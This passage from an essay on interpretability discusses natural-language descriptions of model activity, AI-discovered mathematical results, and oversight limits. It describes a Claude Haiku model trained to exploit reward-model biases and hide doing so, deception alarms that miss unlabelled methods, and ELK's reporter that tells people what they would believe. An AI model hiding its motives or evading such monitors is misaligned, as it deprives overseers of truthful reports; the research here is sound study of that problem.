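Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies the activity, not whether it explains what the activity does. Suppose a description states that the activity occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activity, the second could be false without lowering the score.

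Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have tested some explanations in other ways. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activity mentioned a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activity, and steered Claude with the difference between the two. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended. Such experiments can support a specific explanation, but they are easiest when researchers know what change to expect. For a concept without a name, researchers could instead give people the descriptions and ask them to predict which new inputs produce similar activity.

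### Mathematics from AI

In 2026, AI systems solved many famous problems in mathematics, often in ways that surprised experts. If machine concepts generally could not be expressed in human terms, people might struggle to state or follow these results.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It held that if such a map is reversible near every point, then it's reversible as a whole. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 20, crediting work by the AI system Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao states it in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With $u = 1 + z_1 z_2$ and $v = 4 + 3z_1 z_2$ as abbreviations, the map turns $(z_1, z_2,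 z_3)$ into

$$\big(u^3 z_3 + z_2^2\, u v,\;\; z_2 + 3 z_1 u^2 z_3 + 3 z_1 z_2^2\, v,\;\; 2z_1 - 3z_1^2 z_2 - z_1^3 z_3\big)$$

The map sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so nobody can tell from the result which of the three points was the input. Anyone can check this with school algebra. A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is $-2$ everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point.

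Stating the example was easier than understanding why it works. Tao writes that it looks like "a massive miracle", because 1,329 coefficients that could have been non-zero all cancel. Other mathematicians then found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote that explanation with fewer apparent miracles, though some remarkable steps remain. The title of Tao's post about another AI-assisted counterexample, *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026), suggests there is more to understand.

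Long proofs can be understandable too. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is roughly that if a low-degree polynomial has many yes-or-no inputs, always gives a value between 0 and 1, and varies enough, then at least one input substantially influences it. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof that the company's research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the program Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it, though he had not yet done so himself.

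A Lean proof spells out every step in a fixed formal vocabulary, so it is an extreme case of a long description. Mathematicians still wanted a higher-level explanation. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which was prepared using public Anthropic models, reorganised the proof around four main steps, gave these names such as the "routing lemma", and related each one to earlier mathematics. This fits both sides of the argument about words, because existing vocabulary was enough to state and check the proof, but people understood it more easily once its main ideas had names.

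None of this shows that people can describe the internal features that led a model to a result. AlphaZero's surprising bishop move also has a short description in ordinary chess notation, but the concept behind it was much harder to convey. Tao notes that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample, so something must have guided the search. The later geometric explanation may match that guidance or be unrelated to it.

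Mathematics is also a favourable case for human vocabulary. People posed these problems in their own terms, and a proof counts only if a person can follow it or a proof checker can verify it. Later in November, Aaronson listed AI proofs of other famous results, including the Riemann hypothesis, which show how widely this applies. But how a model judges which approach looks promising doesn't have to be something a person can follow or a proof checker can verify.

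### Oversight with an incomplete vocabulary

Researchers hope to use labels to supervise AI, for example by raising an alarm when a feature labelled "deception" is active. The alarm won't go off if a model deceives people by a method nobody has labelled, or if the relevant feature has a harmless-sounding label. In Chronos, most features had no label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for some individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. AI investigators that could read natural-language descriptions of the model's activity found this motive, even without access to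 the model's training data. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive.

Free descriptions can therefore cover more than a fixed list of labels. In this case, though, the hidden motive was one people already understood, and the researchers knew what it was because they had planted it. Šekrst and Geld object that descriptions are hardest to check where they would be most valuable, because nobody knows the true motives of an ordinary model.

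*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why training a model to give good answers may not solve this. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal activity might then contain the information that the diamond is gone, while people watching the video believe it is safe.

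To extract that information, people could train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal activity, rewarding it for correct answers in cases they can check. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases. One translates that information into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

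| Situation | People can check it | Translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the video shows this | Yes | No | No |
| The diamond is gone but a picture hides this | No | No | Yes |

The training cases come from the first two rows, so they can't distinguish the translator from the imitator. Adding cases with fake pictures helps only if people can recognise the fakes, and a capable AI might know of tricks that people can't detect. Imitation may even be easier to learn than translation. If the AI has very different concepts from people, translating "the diamond is there" into its terms could be complicated, while the AI may already predict human beliefs well.

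Natural language autoencoders don't learn from human answers about the model's beliefs, which removes one incentive to imitate people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the verbalizer may report honestly even if the original model would not, because its reward depends on conveying the model's internal activity. But the verbalizer is first trained on summaries of the text the model was reading, so it learns to describe what a reader would notice. Later training rewards it for identifying the activity, and Šekrst and Geld argue that it can do this without accurately describing what the model believes.

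A new word could have the same ambiguity. Suppose people coin a word for "the diamond is really there" and teach it to a model using only cases they can check. The model could learn the intended meaning, or it could learn "people would believe the diamond is there". Both meanings would fit every training example, and the model might give the intended definition in either case if asked to explain the word.
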